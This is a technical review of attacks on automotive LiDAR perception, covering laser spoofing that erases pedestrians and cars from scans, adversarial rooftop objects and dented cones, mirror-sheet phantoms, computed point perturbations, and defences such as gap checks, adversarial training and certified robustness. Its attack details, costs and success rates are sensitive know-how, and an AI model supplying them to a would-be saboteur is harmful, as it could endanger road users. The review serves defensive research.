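A LiDAR can receive several pulses of light during one measurement, and most sensors keep only the strongest by default. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that exploits this default and a filter found in nearly all LiDAR systems. The filter, which runs in the sensor or the driving software, deletes points less than about a metre from the sensor because they are inaccurate and often come from the vehicle's own roof. If an attacker sends a strong false pulse that produces a point in this zone, the sensor keeps it instead of the real echo, and the filter then deletes it, leaving no point in that direction. Switching off the filter in the driving software is not enough to prevent this, because sensors often have their own filter that users cannot change.

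This method works only if the false pulse arrives at the right moment, so the randomised timing of newer sensors defeats it. Hiding an object does not require such precise timing, because the attacker only has to move its points away from their true position, to any distance. In their 2023 comparison of nine LiDARs, Sato and colleagues showed that pulses not synchronised with the sensor move an object's points to random distances. This attack could erase more than 5,000 points in a 10 m by 10 m area, enough to hide five cars. A 2017 attack with a steady beam hid only a 42 cm wide metal plate, for less than four seconds.

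Pulse fingerprinting, which makes a sensor accept only echoes that match its own pulse pattern, resisted the 2023 attack much better. Sato and colleagues infer that the pattern is the gap between two pulses, which changes from one measurement to the next. The sensor has to tolerate small deviations, or it would reject some of its own echoes. A dense stream of foreign pulses therefore sometimes matches by chance, and the 2025 attack produces enough matches to overwhelm the check within a limited sector. A stricter check would need more pulses per measurement, which would either increase the laser light and possibly endanger people's eyes, or require weaker pulses and shorten the range.

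With the sensor stationary, the new attack removed all the points from Hesai's AT128 and 96% from its XT32 in a sector 20° wide and 16° high. The 2023 attack never removed more than about 20% from either. In a sector 60° wide, the new attack removed 90% from the AT128 and 38% from the XT32, so fingerprinting still limits how much of the scene an attacker can erase. Some manufacturers implement fingerprinting more strictly than others, and even the older attack removed all the points from a third sensor, the Livox Mid-360, in a 20° sector. In an outdoor test with the XT32, Apollo's version of PointPillars failed to detect a car 12 m away 98% of the time over 15 seconds.

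### Tests at walking pace

Sato and colleagues list eight earlier studies that attacked a physical LiDAR. Three used a moving sensor, and none used a vehicle controlled by driving software. In the fastest test, Cao and colleagues drove a car at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone 5 m away. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points in 92.7% of cases and all of them in 83.6%.

Cao and colleagues also tested how much of an object an attacker has to remove to hide it. They took 100 cars and 100 pedestrians that detectors find easily in KITTI scans and deleted the points in a sector that they widened one degree at a time. Covering a car completely took 24° on average, but Apollo's confidence fell below its threshold at 15° and PointPillars' at 6°. For pedestrians, full coverage took 8°, and the two detectors failed at 3° and 2°.

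They also simulated a car running Apollo as it accelerated to 32 km/h towards a stationary car or a pedestrian at a crossing. In some runs it hit the obstacle even though the attack hid it for only 40% of the drive. While the obstacle was hidden, the software sped up to its target speed, and when the obstacle reappeared the car had too little distance left to stop. The simulation assumed that every point in the attacked sector vanished, which the attack did not achieve in the test with the real car.

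### A car at 60 km/h

For the road-speed test, Sato and colleagues had a person drive a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR along a private road towards a pedestrian standing 2 m beside the lane. They made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h, and ran a detector on the scans. The detector did not control the car, so the test measured what the LiDAR and detector missed, not how an automated vehicle would have reacted.

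The experiments used two sensors. The Livox Horizon has randomised timing but no fingerprinting, so the 2023 attack was sufficient. The AT128 has fingerprinting and required the new attack. An attack counted as successful when the detector missed the pedestrian, and the table shows how often this happened.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack at 60 km/h | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack at 60 km/h |
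|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The headline result of 96% comes from the Horizon, the sensor without fingerprinting, and is unrelated to the 96% of points that the XT32 lost indoors. It is also based on little data. At ten scans a second, four runs give about 24 scans in each 10 m band, so 96% means the detector found the pedestrian in only about one of them. Driving faster did not weaken the attack.

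Sato and colleagues' braking distance of 20 m leaves out the reaction time. Including it raises the distance to about 28 m, so with the Horizon LiDAR, the pedestrian stayed hidden past the point where the car had to start braking.

The result for the fingerprinted AT128 is weaker than the study's summary suggests. Between 20 and 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without an attack as with one. Sato and colleagues attribute the attack's reduced effect at short range to scans in which their device failed to pick up the sensor's light, which the new attack needs. Beyond 40 m, the attack hid the pedestrian completely, while the detector found them in most scans without an attack. With this sensor, a vehicle at 60 km/h might still have stopped in time on a dry road, but it would not have on a slippery road, where it needs 48 m.

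Keio University's press statement on the study, *Discovery of a Method to Disable Autonomous Driving Sensors* (2025), reports that the team could disable the sensors of a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h from 110 m away. The attack began at that distance, but the published success rates start 70 m from the pedestrian, by which point the car had reached its test speed.

In another test at 60 km/h, Sato and colleagues injected a phantom wall into the scans of an older Velodyne VLP-32c. The wall contained about 1,000 points when the car was 20 to 30 m away from it, and fewer at other distances. A phantom can trigger hard braking even if it appears in only a few scans, whereas a removal attack has to keep working over many consecutive scans.

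### A collision at 5 km/h

Sato and colleagues separately tested the effect on an automated vehicle at much lower speed. They placed an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV in the path of a small development vehicle, which had a VLP-32c and ran the open-source driving software Autoware. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m before the mock car. Under attack, it drove into the mock car at up to 5 km/h, a speed chosen to avoid damage. When the attack instead created a phantom wall, the vehicle stopped from 15 km/h and stayed stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

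This is the only one of their removal tests in which losing the points led to a collision, and it used the easiest target. The VLP-32c has neither randomised timing nor fingerprinting, and Autoware's detector in this test simply groups neighbouring points into clusters. The low speed made aiming easier, but a vehicle at 5 km/h can stop within a metre, so the attack had to hide the mock car almost until contact. Together, the two experiments make a collision at road speed plausible for a vehicle that relies on a LiDAR without fingerprinting, although nobody has demonstrated one.

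### Could it happen on a public road?

The attack device cost about $2,300, and the laboratory instruments it needed cost roughly another $10,000. Sato and colleagues also list the engineering effort as an obstacle. Their device tracks a vehicle only horizontally, so they assume a flat, straight road and a LiDAR at a known height. They argue that vehicles drive fast mainly on such roads, and they see no major technical barrier to an attack in public traffic.

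The cost of the attack would therefore do little to deter a determined saboteur, though the skill required rules out casual vandalism. Sato and colleagues suggest that someone might prefer this attack to throwing rocks because it would damage the reputation of automated driving. They did not test a commercial robotaxi, which may have countermeasures.

Sato and colleagues informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight companies that develop automated driving before publishing, according to their conference slides. The slides mention one response, from a car manufacturer that asked for more time to investigate the impact before publication. Keio University states that the team delayed releasing the findings so that companies could develop countermeasures.

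### Noticing that part of the scan is wrong

The simplest defence is to check for missing data. On an ordinary road, some beams in every horizontal direction hit the ground or another object, so a sector without points is suspicious. Cao and colleagues sort the points by horizontal angle and raise an alarm if a gap is wider than 1°, which takes about 8 milliseconds per scan. This check detected all 3,000 simulated attacks and all 611 scans from real attacks on a VLP-16, with no false alarms in 75 normal scans from that sensor.

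On about 7,500 normal KITTI scans, the false alarm rate was 0.02%, or one or two scans. At ten scans a second, that would be one false alarm in about eight minutes of driving. A vehicle could reduce this rate by raising an alarm only when a gap persists over several scans. But KITTI contains no rain, and standing water can also leave gaps in a scan.

The check fails if the 2023 and 2025 attacks leave scattered points behind, because the sector is then not empty. Sato and colleagues propose detecting the scatter itself, for example by measuring how random the points are, and expect this to be easy. Snow also scatters points, but it surrounds the vehicle and its false points lie mostly close to the sensor. A roadside attack disturbs one sector, whose direction changes as the vehicle passes the device. The group returned to detection in a journal article, Suzuki, Sato and colleagues' *From Lab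 to Road* (2025), which also covers how to carry out such attacks.

Neither alarm restores the lost points, but an early one gives the vehicle room to stop. If the attack began when the vehicle was 100 m from the pedestrian and travelling at 60 km/h, and the vehicle recognised it one second later, it would have 83 m left and could stop by braking gently at 1.7 m/s². It would not need to know whether mud, a defect or a laser had caused the fault, because slowing down is right in all three cases. An attacker could still exploit this response to block a road, as with a phantom, so a robotaxi company would need a way to get its vehicles moving again.

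Tracking objects from earlier scans helps less. A tracker can maintain a pedestrian's track through a short gap in detections only if the detector has already found them, and an attack that starts 110 m away can hide them from the beginning.

### Shadows, cameras and radar

*Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) reverses the shadow test for phantoms by searching a scan for shadows and then for the objects that cast them. This works against attacks that confuse the detector with additional points and leave the real ones roughly in place. When Cao and colleagues deleted all of an object's points, the method detected none of the 80 attacks, because it relies on finding points in front of the shadow.

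Cao and colleagues then changed the method to raise an alarm for any large shadow that no detected object explains. The new version caught 91.2% of the attacks but also raised an alarm in 17.5% of normal scans, which would mean almost two false alarms a second. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) adds that an attack which removes only a few well-chosen points is hard to tell from ordinary sparsity. This matters most at motorway distances, where a car returns only a couple of dozen points.

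CARLO, a shadow test that protects against phantoms, makes removal slightly easier. PointPillars sometimes still detects a real car from the few points that remain, but CARLO misclassifies the sparse cluster as a phantom and deletes the box. With CARLO, the sector needed to hide a car shrank from 8.8° to 8.0° on average.

Cameras should be a stronger defence because the attack leaves the pedestrian in the image, but how much they help depends on how the software combines the sensors. Cao and colleagues tested three systems that fuse camera and LiDAR data. Blanking a 15° sector of the LiDAR data cut the detection rate for cars from 72% to 8% in one, from 82% to 6% in another and from 44% to 1% in Autoware's. Autoware accepts an object only if the camera and LiDAR detections overlap by at least half, so it discards a car that the camera detects correctly if the LiDAR detects nothing there.

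*SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on automated vehicles, likewise states that a collision requires LiDAR to dominate the fusion. The vehicle could instead brake when any one sensor reports an obstacle, but it would then also brake for every sensor's false alarms.

Comparing sensors to detect an attack has a similar difficulty. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) points out that such comparisons assume mismatches are rare and indicate spoofing. In the AT128 runs, however, the detector missed the pedestrian in about half of the scans between 20 and 40 m without any attack, so a camera that detected the pedestrian would often have disagreed with the LiDAR.

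When a LiDAR sector looks abnormal, a better rule would be for the software to stop treating missing points there as a sign of a free road, and to brake for whatever the camera or radar detects in that direction. Sato and colleagues caution that cameras and radar are also vulnerable, but an attacker would have to fool them at the same time as the LiDAR and in the same direction. They think a second LiDAR offers less protection, because sensors on one vehicle usually cover different areas and an attacker could use several devices.

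### Losing track of the vehicle's own position

Removing points can also mislead a vehicle about where it is. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) attacks scan matching, which many vehicles use to find their position by comparing scans. Some points matter far more than others for this. On a street with long, plain walls, the walls fix the vehicle's sideways position but hardly its position along the street, which may depend on a few signposts or a single building corner.

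Their score for the importance of a point expresses this as

importance = |u · v|,

where u is the direction in which the whole scan fixes the vehicle's position least firmly, and v the direction in which that one point fixes it most firmly. Both have length 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. For the street with plain walls, it is close to 1 for the signposts and close to 0 for the walls. A place is vulnerable if its important points all lie in roughly the same direction, since a single attack can then cover them. Among buildings on all sides, the undisturbed points usually keep the position accurate.

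Nagata and colleagues tested point removal and false-wall injection on a ground vehicle with a VLP-32c and three common scan-matching programs. Removal shifted the calculated path by 4.2 to 8.4 m, and injection shifted it by 2.8 to 4.8 m. By their figures, an error of 0.29 m is enough for a vehicle to touch the lane marking on a local road, and 0.74 m on a highway. Injection had often done more damage than removal in simulation, but on the real sensor it reached only 8 to 10 of the 32 beams.

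The simulations also suggest a simple defence, which is to filter out the scattered points an attack can leave behind before matching. In the most vulnerable places, one program's average error was 8.8 m when the attack left scattered points, but only 1.3 m when the points simply disappeared. Filtering would therefore remove much of that program's error, though it did not help another program.

The experiment assumes that the vehicle finds its position by LiDAR, without satellite positioning or inertial sensors, and that it follows a fixed route, as an automated bus does. Vehicles that also use those sensors are harder to mislead, which is why Nagata and colleagues' later work includes an inertial check. Operators can apply the vulnerability score to their own routes and add sensors or slow down where it is high.

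An attacker may be able to remove points without a laser. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) describes sheets of infrared-absorbing material beside the road that erase landmarks from the scan. Randomised timing and fingerprinting do not work against these sheets, because no false pulse reaches the sensor. The paper recommends raising an alert when points suddenly disappear from regions that matter for positioning and do not return.

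## Altered shapes: physical objects and computed perturbations that mislead detectors

An attacker can make a detector fail while the LiDAR works correctly. Some researchers build physical objects whose shape causes the failure, and others change the recorded points in software. Randomised timing and pulse fingerprinting do not help against the physical objects, because every return from them is a genuine echo.

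### A rooftop load that hides a car

In the best-known early experiment, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) hid a whole car from a LiDAR detector by placing a strange object on its roof (*Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*). They chose the roof because other traffic rarely blocks the view of it and people do carry furniture and canoes there.

Their design starts from a rounded mesh of 320 triangles that extends at most 0.7 m sideways and 0.5 m up or down from its centre. A program calculates where the beams of KITTI's LiDAR would hit the mesh, adds those points to a recorded scan and runs the detector. It then moves the corners of the mesh to reduce

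loss = −Σ IoU × log(1 − s) + 0.001 × roughness.

The sum covers every predicted box whose confidence s and overlap with the car's true box (IoU) both exceed 0.1. A box with an overlap of 0.8 adds 1.84 to the loss at a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.08 at a confidence of 0.1. The search therefore lowers the confidence of every box that could reveal the car, while the roughness term keeps the surface smooth. Because the search uses thousands of cars, one shape works on many of them.

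The object hid 77% of the cars that PIXOR, a detector that works on an overhead map, had found without it. It hid 58% of those found by PointPillars and 32% of those found by PointRCNN. PointRCNN proposes a box from every point on a car, so a nearby car with many points was almost impossible to hide. The rounded shape had little effect before the search deformed it.

Ordinary objects can cause the same failure by accident. An unaltered couch on the roof hid 23% of cars from PIXOR, and deforming the couch's surface by at most 3 cm raised this to 69%.

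These results are for detectors from 2018 and 2019, and all the added points were simulated. A car also counted as hidden if its remaining box overlapped the true one by less than 0.7 seen from above, though such a box could still be good enough to brake for.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, tested the rooftop design again on five detectors. They also 3D-printed one object, put it on a small car and found that the attack worked on a real LiDAR. They say results are hard to compare because few groups share their code and hardware varies. Definitions of success also vary. Cheng and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of average precision (AP) that the detector loses, whereas Tu and colleagues count hidden cars.

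### A traffic cone that camera and LiDAR software both miss

A camera might find what the LiDAR detector misses, so Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, looked for shapes that both would miss. A dent in a surface changes the distances a LiDAR measures and the shading in a camera image. The researchers started with a 1 m tall traffic cone, a bench and a toy car, and moved each corner of the mesh by at most 2 cm in each direction.

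The white-box attack targeted two LiDAR networks from Baidu's Apollo software and two camera networks, one from Apollo and the other YOLO v3. An attack counted as successful only if the LiDAR and camera networks both missed the object, in which case no rule for combining their outputs could recover it.

When the objects were inserted digitally into 100 KITTI scenes, 7 m ahead of the vehicle, the attack succeeded every time with the cone and the bench and in 91% to 97% of cases with the toy car. Random dents of similar size succeeded in only 8% of cases, so the pattern of the damage matters. In a survey of 105 people, the altered cone looked no more suspicious than a normal one.

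The physical evidence is more limited. On a real road with a 64-beam LiDAR, an older Apollo network detected a printed cube 75 cm wide in 1 of 108 scans, and a plain box of the same size in 84 of 99. This improves on the earlier *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), in which Apollo detected a printed object in none of 36 scans, but an ordinary box in only 12 of 18. Cao and colleagues tested camera and LiDAR together only in miniature, with a 15 cm cone on a paper road, a smartphone camera and a 16-beam LiDAR. Both networks missed the cone at 18 of 20 positions.

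In a simulator, a vehicle running Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for a normal cone every time. Hitting a hollow cone does little harm, but an attacker could fill it with granite. Cao and colleagues did not test the cone on a real automated vehicle, and Apollo's networks from that period are now several generations old.

### An empty patch of road that becomes a car

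Removing points can also make a detector detect an object that isn't there. In *Invisible but Detected* (USENIX Security 2025), Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues laid a mirror sheet flat on the road. The mirror reflects the laser pulses away from the sensor, as calm water does, and leaves a gap in the road points, where PointPillars detected a car.

This happens because KITTI's annotators also drew boxes around completely hidden cars, using the camera images and neighbouring scans. Of the 28,242 labelled cars, 332 have no LiDAR points in their boxes and about a tenth have ten or fewer. A network trained on these boxes learns that a car-sized gap can indicate a car. Detectors that divide space into voxels or pillars process empty cells as well as full ones, so the gap itself affects their output.

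To find the best gap, Kobayashi and colleagues simulated sheets of different sizes and counted how often the detector reported a car at distances from 7 to 17 m. The smallest of the best-performing sheets was 5 m long and about 1.5 m wide, roughly the footprint of a car. In simulation, it fooled PointPillars in every scan between 11 and 21 m, and the voxel-based SECOND almost as reliably. It never fooled PointRCNN, which builds its boxes from points it has classified as part of an object.

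With a real sheet and a stationary 64-beam LiDAR on a road, PointPillars falsely detected a car in all scans at 10 m and in 98% at 15 m, but in none at 5, 20 or 25 m. The false detection would therefore last for less than 15 m of driving, or about one second at 50 km/h. That is long enough to trigger braking, and because a vehicle needs 21 m to stop from that speed, it would brake as hard as it can.

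The attack depends heavily on how annotators label the training data. It failed against versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes or on Lyft's driving dataset, where annotators label only objects with LiDAR points on them. It also became much less effective after Kobayashi and colleagues relabelled KITTI in a similar way. However, removing the labels for hidden cars makes the data less useful for training software to track objects while they are out of sight.

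Their defence, BBValidator, raises the bottom of each predicted box to exclude road points, then counts the points left inside. With the bottom raised by 5 cm and a minimum of 8 points, it rejected the phantom in all 111 scans in which the attack had worked. The detector's AP on normal KITTI scans changed by less than 0.02 points.

That average is weak evidence for motorway driving. At the 111 m needed to stop from 130 km/h, the rear of a car returns only about nine points, so the check could delete a dark car. Applying the check only within about 30 m would be safer, since the phantoms appeared no farther away than that.

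Adding a camera does not always help. Kobayashi and colleagues also tested a system that accepts an object if either the camera or the LiDAR detects it. This system accepted the phantom even though the camera detected no car. A system that requires both sensors to detect an object would reject the phantom, but it would also discard a real car whose LiDAR points an attacker has removed.

### Calculating the most harmful change

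Many researchers skip the physical object and alter the recorded points directly. According to *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), such attacks shift, delete or add points in the detector's digital input and require no change to the scene. Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2026), in *LiDAR-SHIELD*, write the search for harmful shifts as

maximise L(f(P + δ), G) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every point i.

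P is the scan, δ the set of shifts, f the detector, G the true boxes and L the detector's error. ε is the farthest any point may move. Repeating the search with smaller values of ε shows how small a shift can be and still mislead the detector.

With full access to the network, a program can calculate which direction of movement increases the error fastest for each point. It moves all the points a small step in those directions, pulls back any that have passed the limit, and repeats this 40 times. It can also delete the points that most influence the error, or add new ones where the influence is strongest and then adjust their positions.

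On KITTI, computed shifts of at most 5 cm per point left the detector PointPillars with 33% of its mean average precision (mAP), and shifts of at most 10 cm left it with 11%. SECOND, another detector, kept 91% and 65% under the same limits. Random jitter of similar size is far less harmful. In the *Robo3D* benchmark, it left PointPillars with 71% of its KITTI score. Deleting the 1.5% most influential points left PointPillars with 57% of its mAP and SECOND with 68%.

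### Four detectors and five attacks

In July 2026, Chandorkar and colleagues tested whether newer detectors withstand such changes better than older ones. Using nuScenes and Waymo data, they compared two voxel-based detectors, CenterPoint and the newer FocalFormer3D, with two pillar-based ones, PointPillars and the newer PillarNeSt.

Three of the attacks shift, add or delete points to minimise the confidence of the detector's boxes. A fourth, the feature attack, weakens the internal signals that contribute most to a detection and strengthens the irrelevant ones. The fifth, LiDAttack, is a black-box attack, which uses only the detector's output. It tries many variants, keeps the most harmful and changes them at random. The table shows the share of its AP for cars that each detector lost on nuScenes.

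| Detector | Cells | Clean mAP | Shifted points | Added points | Deleted points | Feature attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (older) | voxels | 58.0 | 65.5% | 3.9% | 15.1% | 16.6% | −0.1% |
| FocalFormer3D (newer) | voxels | 70.5 | 38.9% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 17.5% | 0.3% |
| PointPillars (older) | pillars | 35.9 | 10.0% | 85.4% | 25.9% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| PillarNeSt (newer) | pillars | 66.9 | 20.2% | 32.2% | 24.6% | 8.0% | 0.0% |

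The voxel-based detectors were most vulnerable to shifted points, and the pillar-based ones to added points. Chandorkar and colleagues suggest that small voxels make a network depend on the exact position of each point. A pillar merges everything above one patch of ground, so small shifts matter less, but a few extra points can change the summary of the whole column. Waymo's denser scans, made with more laser beams, gave no protection against shifted points. On these scans, the two voxel-based detectors lost about 90% of their AP for cars, and the pillar-based ones lost 9% and 19%.

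Gkillas and colleagues found the opposite on KITTI, where shifts hurt the pillar-based PointPillars far more than the voxel-based SECOND. The two groups used different scans and different voxel detectors. One group searched for shifts that reduced the confidence of boxes, and the other for shifts that increased the detector's overall error. Given these conflicting results, resistance to shifted points is not a sound reason to choose pillars.

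The results for black-box attacks also conflict. LiDAttack reduced the four detectors' AP on nuScenes by at most 2.6%, and Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks. Gkillas and colleagues used a version on KITTI that added 20 points near each object, with up to 1,000 attempts per object. It lowered SECOND's mAP from 70.43 to 52.51, a loss of about 25%.

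Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that recent models are as vulnerable as their predecessors, but their results support this better for people than for cars. Averaged over the five attacks on nuScenes, the newer detectors each lost 17% of their AP for cars, compared with 20% for CenterPoint and 26% for PointPillars. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the newer FocalFormer3D and PillarNeSt lost 36% and 31%, compared with 36% for CenterPoint and 21% for PointPillars.

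Most of the resulting errors were missed objects. Shifted points hid objects within 20 m about as easily as distant ones, even though nearby objects return far more points. When a detector still found the object, it often got the heading wrong, which could make a parked car appear to be pulling out.

### From the recording to the road

To use computed shifts against a vehicle, an attacker would have to change the data between the LiDAR and the detector. An attacker with that access could delete a pedestrian's points, so shifting points by 5 cm adds little danger.

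Producing the shifts from outside is much harder. Faking a point's distance moves it only along its beam, whereas the search shifts points in any direction. Laser spoofing is also too imprecise to reproduce these shifts. Electromagnetic interference can shift real points slightly, but the attacker does not control the direction of each shift, and such shifts did little harm in Jin and colleagues' simulation. The large losses in the table require shifts that are both small and exactly controlled.

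Physical objects avoid these problems, but the LiDAR scans them from a changing distance and angle, so misleading the detector in one scan is not enough. When Cao and colleagues included many positions in their search, the cone's success rate at 5 to 35 m rose from about 80% to 96%.

The attacker also has to know which detector the vehicle uses. The rooftop object that hid 77% of cars from PIXOR hid only 8% from PointPillars. Simulations in *OBJVanish* likewise showed that changing the attributes of a single object does not produce an attack that works across detectors. Combining several objects worked better on most of the detectors, so the paper's method generates 3D models of people with objects.

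Computed perturbations are therefore more useful for stress-testing detectors than for predicting attacks. If shifts of a few centimetres make a detector miss a car 15 m away, the detector is relying on details that have little to do with whether a car is there. Because the search for perturbations targets only the worst case, it does not show how often such details fail by chance.

### Adversarial training

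Adversarial training adds attacked scans with correct labels to the training data. In its full form, it searches for a new harmful change at every training step, which multiplies the computation required. Tu and colleagues reduced this computation by alternating one small change to the rooftop object with one update of the network, restarting from a random shape every 30 steps.

A new object designed against the retrained PIXOR had a success rate of 10.8%, down from 77.3% before retraining. AP on normal scans fell only from 74.37 to 73.97. Training with random rooftop shapes, which requires no attack, lowered the success rate to 14.4% and raised AP to 74.92. Random shapes are almost as good a defense against this attack, and they also prepare the detector for harmless objects such as couches and canoes.

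Cao and colleagues' defenses worked less well against the altered bench. Retraining YOLO v3 on images of such objects lowered the attack's success rate to 69%, and adversarial training with only two search steps per update lowered it to 95%. For the cone, the best input filter left a success rate of 66%.

Training works well for rooftop loads because the car's points are still in the scan, and the network only has to learn to ignore the load. It works badly against sparse phantoms, as Sun and colleagues found, because the detector then also misses real cars that are half hidden. *Hi-ALPS* (2025) adds that this training takes more time and computing power, and that covering every possible random variation is difficult.

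### Proofs of robustness

Adversarial training protects against attacks similar to those in the training data, but a new search may find other attacks that work. Certified robustness is a proof that no change below a given size alters the output, whatever method the attacker uses.

The most common technique, randomized smoothing, makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each and takes a majority vote among the network's answers. *PointCert* (2023) describes how this works for networks that name the object in a point cloud. If the vote is clear enough, the label provably stays the same as long as the total shift is below a certified radius γ. The total is the square root of the sum of all squared shifts, so if each altered point moves by at most η, the proof covers

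number of points = γ² ÷ η².

A certified L2 radius of 0.5 m would cover 25 points that each move 10 cm. It would not cover a 1 cm movement of every point in a 30,000-point scan, which gives an L2 distance of 1.7 m. According to *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025), smoothing does not certify point clouds reliably, and the paper's method instead classifies separate slices of the cloud's frequency spectrum.

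*PointGuard* (2021) assumes a limit on how many points an attacker alters, not on how far they move. It classifies many small random samples of the cloud and returns the label with the most votes. If an attacker alters 5 of 1,000 points, a random sample of 16 contains none of them 92% of the time. The attacker can change at most 8% of the votes, so a label that leads by more than 16 percentage points still wins.

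These proofs apply to single objects already cut out of the scene, but a driving network also has to find the objects. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends smoothing to detectors that combine camera and LiDAR. It certifies that a detector still finds the car ahead if that car turns by up to 30° or its distance changes. The method adds noise to the image and the points and takes the median of the outputs. It divides the range of angles into steps of 0.1°, tests 1,000 noisy copies at each step and calculates how much the output could change between steps. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

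In 62 simulated scenes with a turning car, the fusion detector CLOCs had a certified confidence above 0.8 in 50% of them and a certified box overlap above 0.5 in 53%. Another fusion detector, Focals Conv, reached 100% for confidence but 0% for overlap, so the proof guarantees that it detects the car but not that it places the box accurately. SECOND, which uses only LiDAR, scored 0% on both. The 0.8 threshold is far above the confidence at which planning software typically accepts a box.

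Each turning-car scene needs 600,000 runs of the network, which take more than eight hours at 50 milliseconds per run. These runs happen before deployment, but the vehicle also has to process several noisy copies of every scan while driving. The images measured only 64 by 87 pixels. The method works only for changes that a few numbers can describe, and Huang and colleagues tested it only on the angle and distance of the car ahead. They did not certify any detector against a couch on the roof or a dented cone.

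### Braking for points without a box

Until proofs cover such objects, a simple check outside the network offers more protection. The detector misses the altered cone, but the cone's points remain in the scan. At 7 m, with beams 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° vertically, a cone 1 m tall and 0.5 m wide at the base returns about 200 points. A rule to brake for any solid cluster in the lane would stop the vehicle for the cone and for a car under a strange load, and it also protects against displaced cars. The shadow search of Hau and Demetriou could serve the same purpose, because an object the detector misses still blocks beams from reaching the space behind it.

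The check would also react to dense spray, exhaust and false points from a spoofing laser, so the vehicle should brake gently at first if it has room. It does nothing against point removal, which leaves no cluster to find.

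## ATLAS: nine detectors tested against spoofing

Most spoofing researchers tried their attacks on detectors such as PointPillars and SECOND, which came out in 2018 and process one scan at a time. Newer detectors are more accurate, and many combine several scans. In the *ATLAS* benchmark (June 2026), Zhang, Panse and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology simulated point injection and removal in recorded drives and ran nine detectors from 2021 or later on the results. The detectors that combine several scans lost fewer real vehicles when points disappeared, but they detected more phantom vehicles. The group has not yet checked its results against spoofing hardware.

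### Twelve attacked copies of Waymo Open

The benchmark uses the validation scenes of the Waymo Open Dataset, 195 drives of about 20 seconds recorded at ten scans a second. Zhang and colleagues made twelve altered copies of them, six with phantom vehicles and six with missing points, for a total of more than 460,000 point clouds. Each copy alternates 32 clean scans with 32 attacked ones, so every drive contains three attacks of 3.2 seconds. Spoofing devices can sustain an attack for that long, and the longest history any of the nine detectors uses is 32 scans. Because clean and attacked scans alternate, the results also show how quickly the false data take effect and how quickly a detector recovers.

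To make a phantom, Zhang and colleagues copy the LiDAR points of a labelled vehicle from one Waymo scan and replay them in another. They rotate the copy by up to 11°, place it on the ground 15 to 20 m ahead and up to 3 m to either side, and adjust the points' intensities to suit the distance. The three difficulty levels use 100–200, 300–500 and 500–1,000 points. If Waymo's 64 beams were evenly spaced, the rear of a real car at that distance would return roughly 700 points, so the densest phantoms have about as many points as real cars.

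In half of the injection copies, the phantom keeps a constant position relative to the vehicle, as if the attacker were driving alongside. In the other half, it stays fixed to the road, as if the attacker were standing at the roadside. These fixed phantoms are 15 to 20 m away in the last scan of the attack, and would first appear about 60 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h.

Pasting false points into a scan could make a phantom visible through a lorry. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues sort all real and false points into 2,651 horizontal directions and 64 beams, and compare distances along each ray. They delete any false point that lies behind a real surface. A false point in front of a real surface replaces the points behind it, except that in 1% of cases the nearest real point is kept as a second echo. A dense phantom therefore casts an almost complete shadow, so a shadow test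 has little to detect.

These rules exclude the frustum attack, which places false points behind a real car, even though a sensor that keeps only the strongest echo can record such points.

To simulate point removal, Zhang and colleagues choose a labelled vehicle, follow it from scan to scan, and delete points at random from a sector centred on it, 16° high and 10° to 60° wide. The deletion rates are 97% to 100% for sectors up to 40° wide and 90% for wider ones. Sato and colleagues measured these rates indoors on Hesai's AT128, with the attack device 2 m from the sensor. The XT32 resisted wide attacks much better, so the benchmark represents the more vulnerable of the two sensors.

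The device also sometimes failed to fire in the road tests, so the simulation fires it with a probability that depends on distance. Zhang and colleagues took this probability from the road-test success rates, which average about 46% between 20 and 30 m. Those rates are a poor estimate of how often the device fires because they count missed detections, which were about as common at that distance without an attack.

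### Success rate against average precision

Zhang and colleagues report the attack success rate (ASR). An injection succeeds if any predicted box overlaps the phantom's box with an IoU of at least 0.7, and a removal succeeds if no predicted box overlaps the target vehicle's box by that much. Scans in which the simulated removal device fails to fire do not count.

These attacks barely change average precision. CenterPoint-4f, a version of CenterPoint that merges four scans, has an mAP of 69.1 on clean data. With the densest phantoms fixed to the road, its mAP is still 68.8, but it accepts 45% of them. PTT, which uses 32 scans, scores 0.1 points higher under the weakest injection attack than on clean data, although it accepts 14% to 21% of the phantoms.

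Phantoms change mAP little because each scan contains many objects. Waymo Open has 12 million labelled boxes in about 230,000 scans, or roughly 50 per scan. One phantom in every second scan, accepted 45% of the time, adds about 0.2 false alarms per scan. AP also weights a phantom in the vehicle's lane the same as a false alarm at the far edge of a car park. Removal lowers mAP somewhat more, because the attacked sector can contain other objects, but PTT still loses only 2.6 points under the 60° attack that hides half of its targets.

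### Fewer lost vehicles, more phantoms

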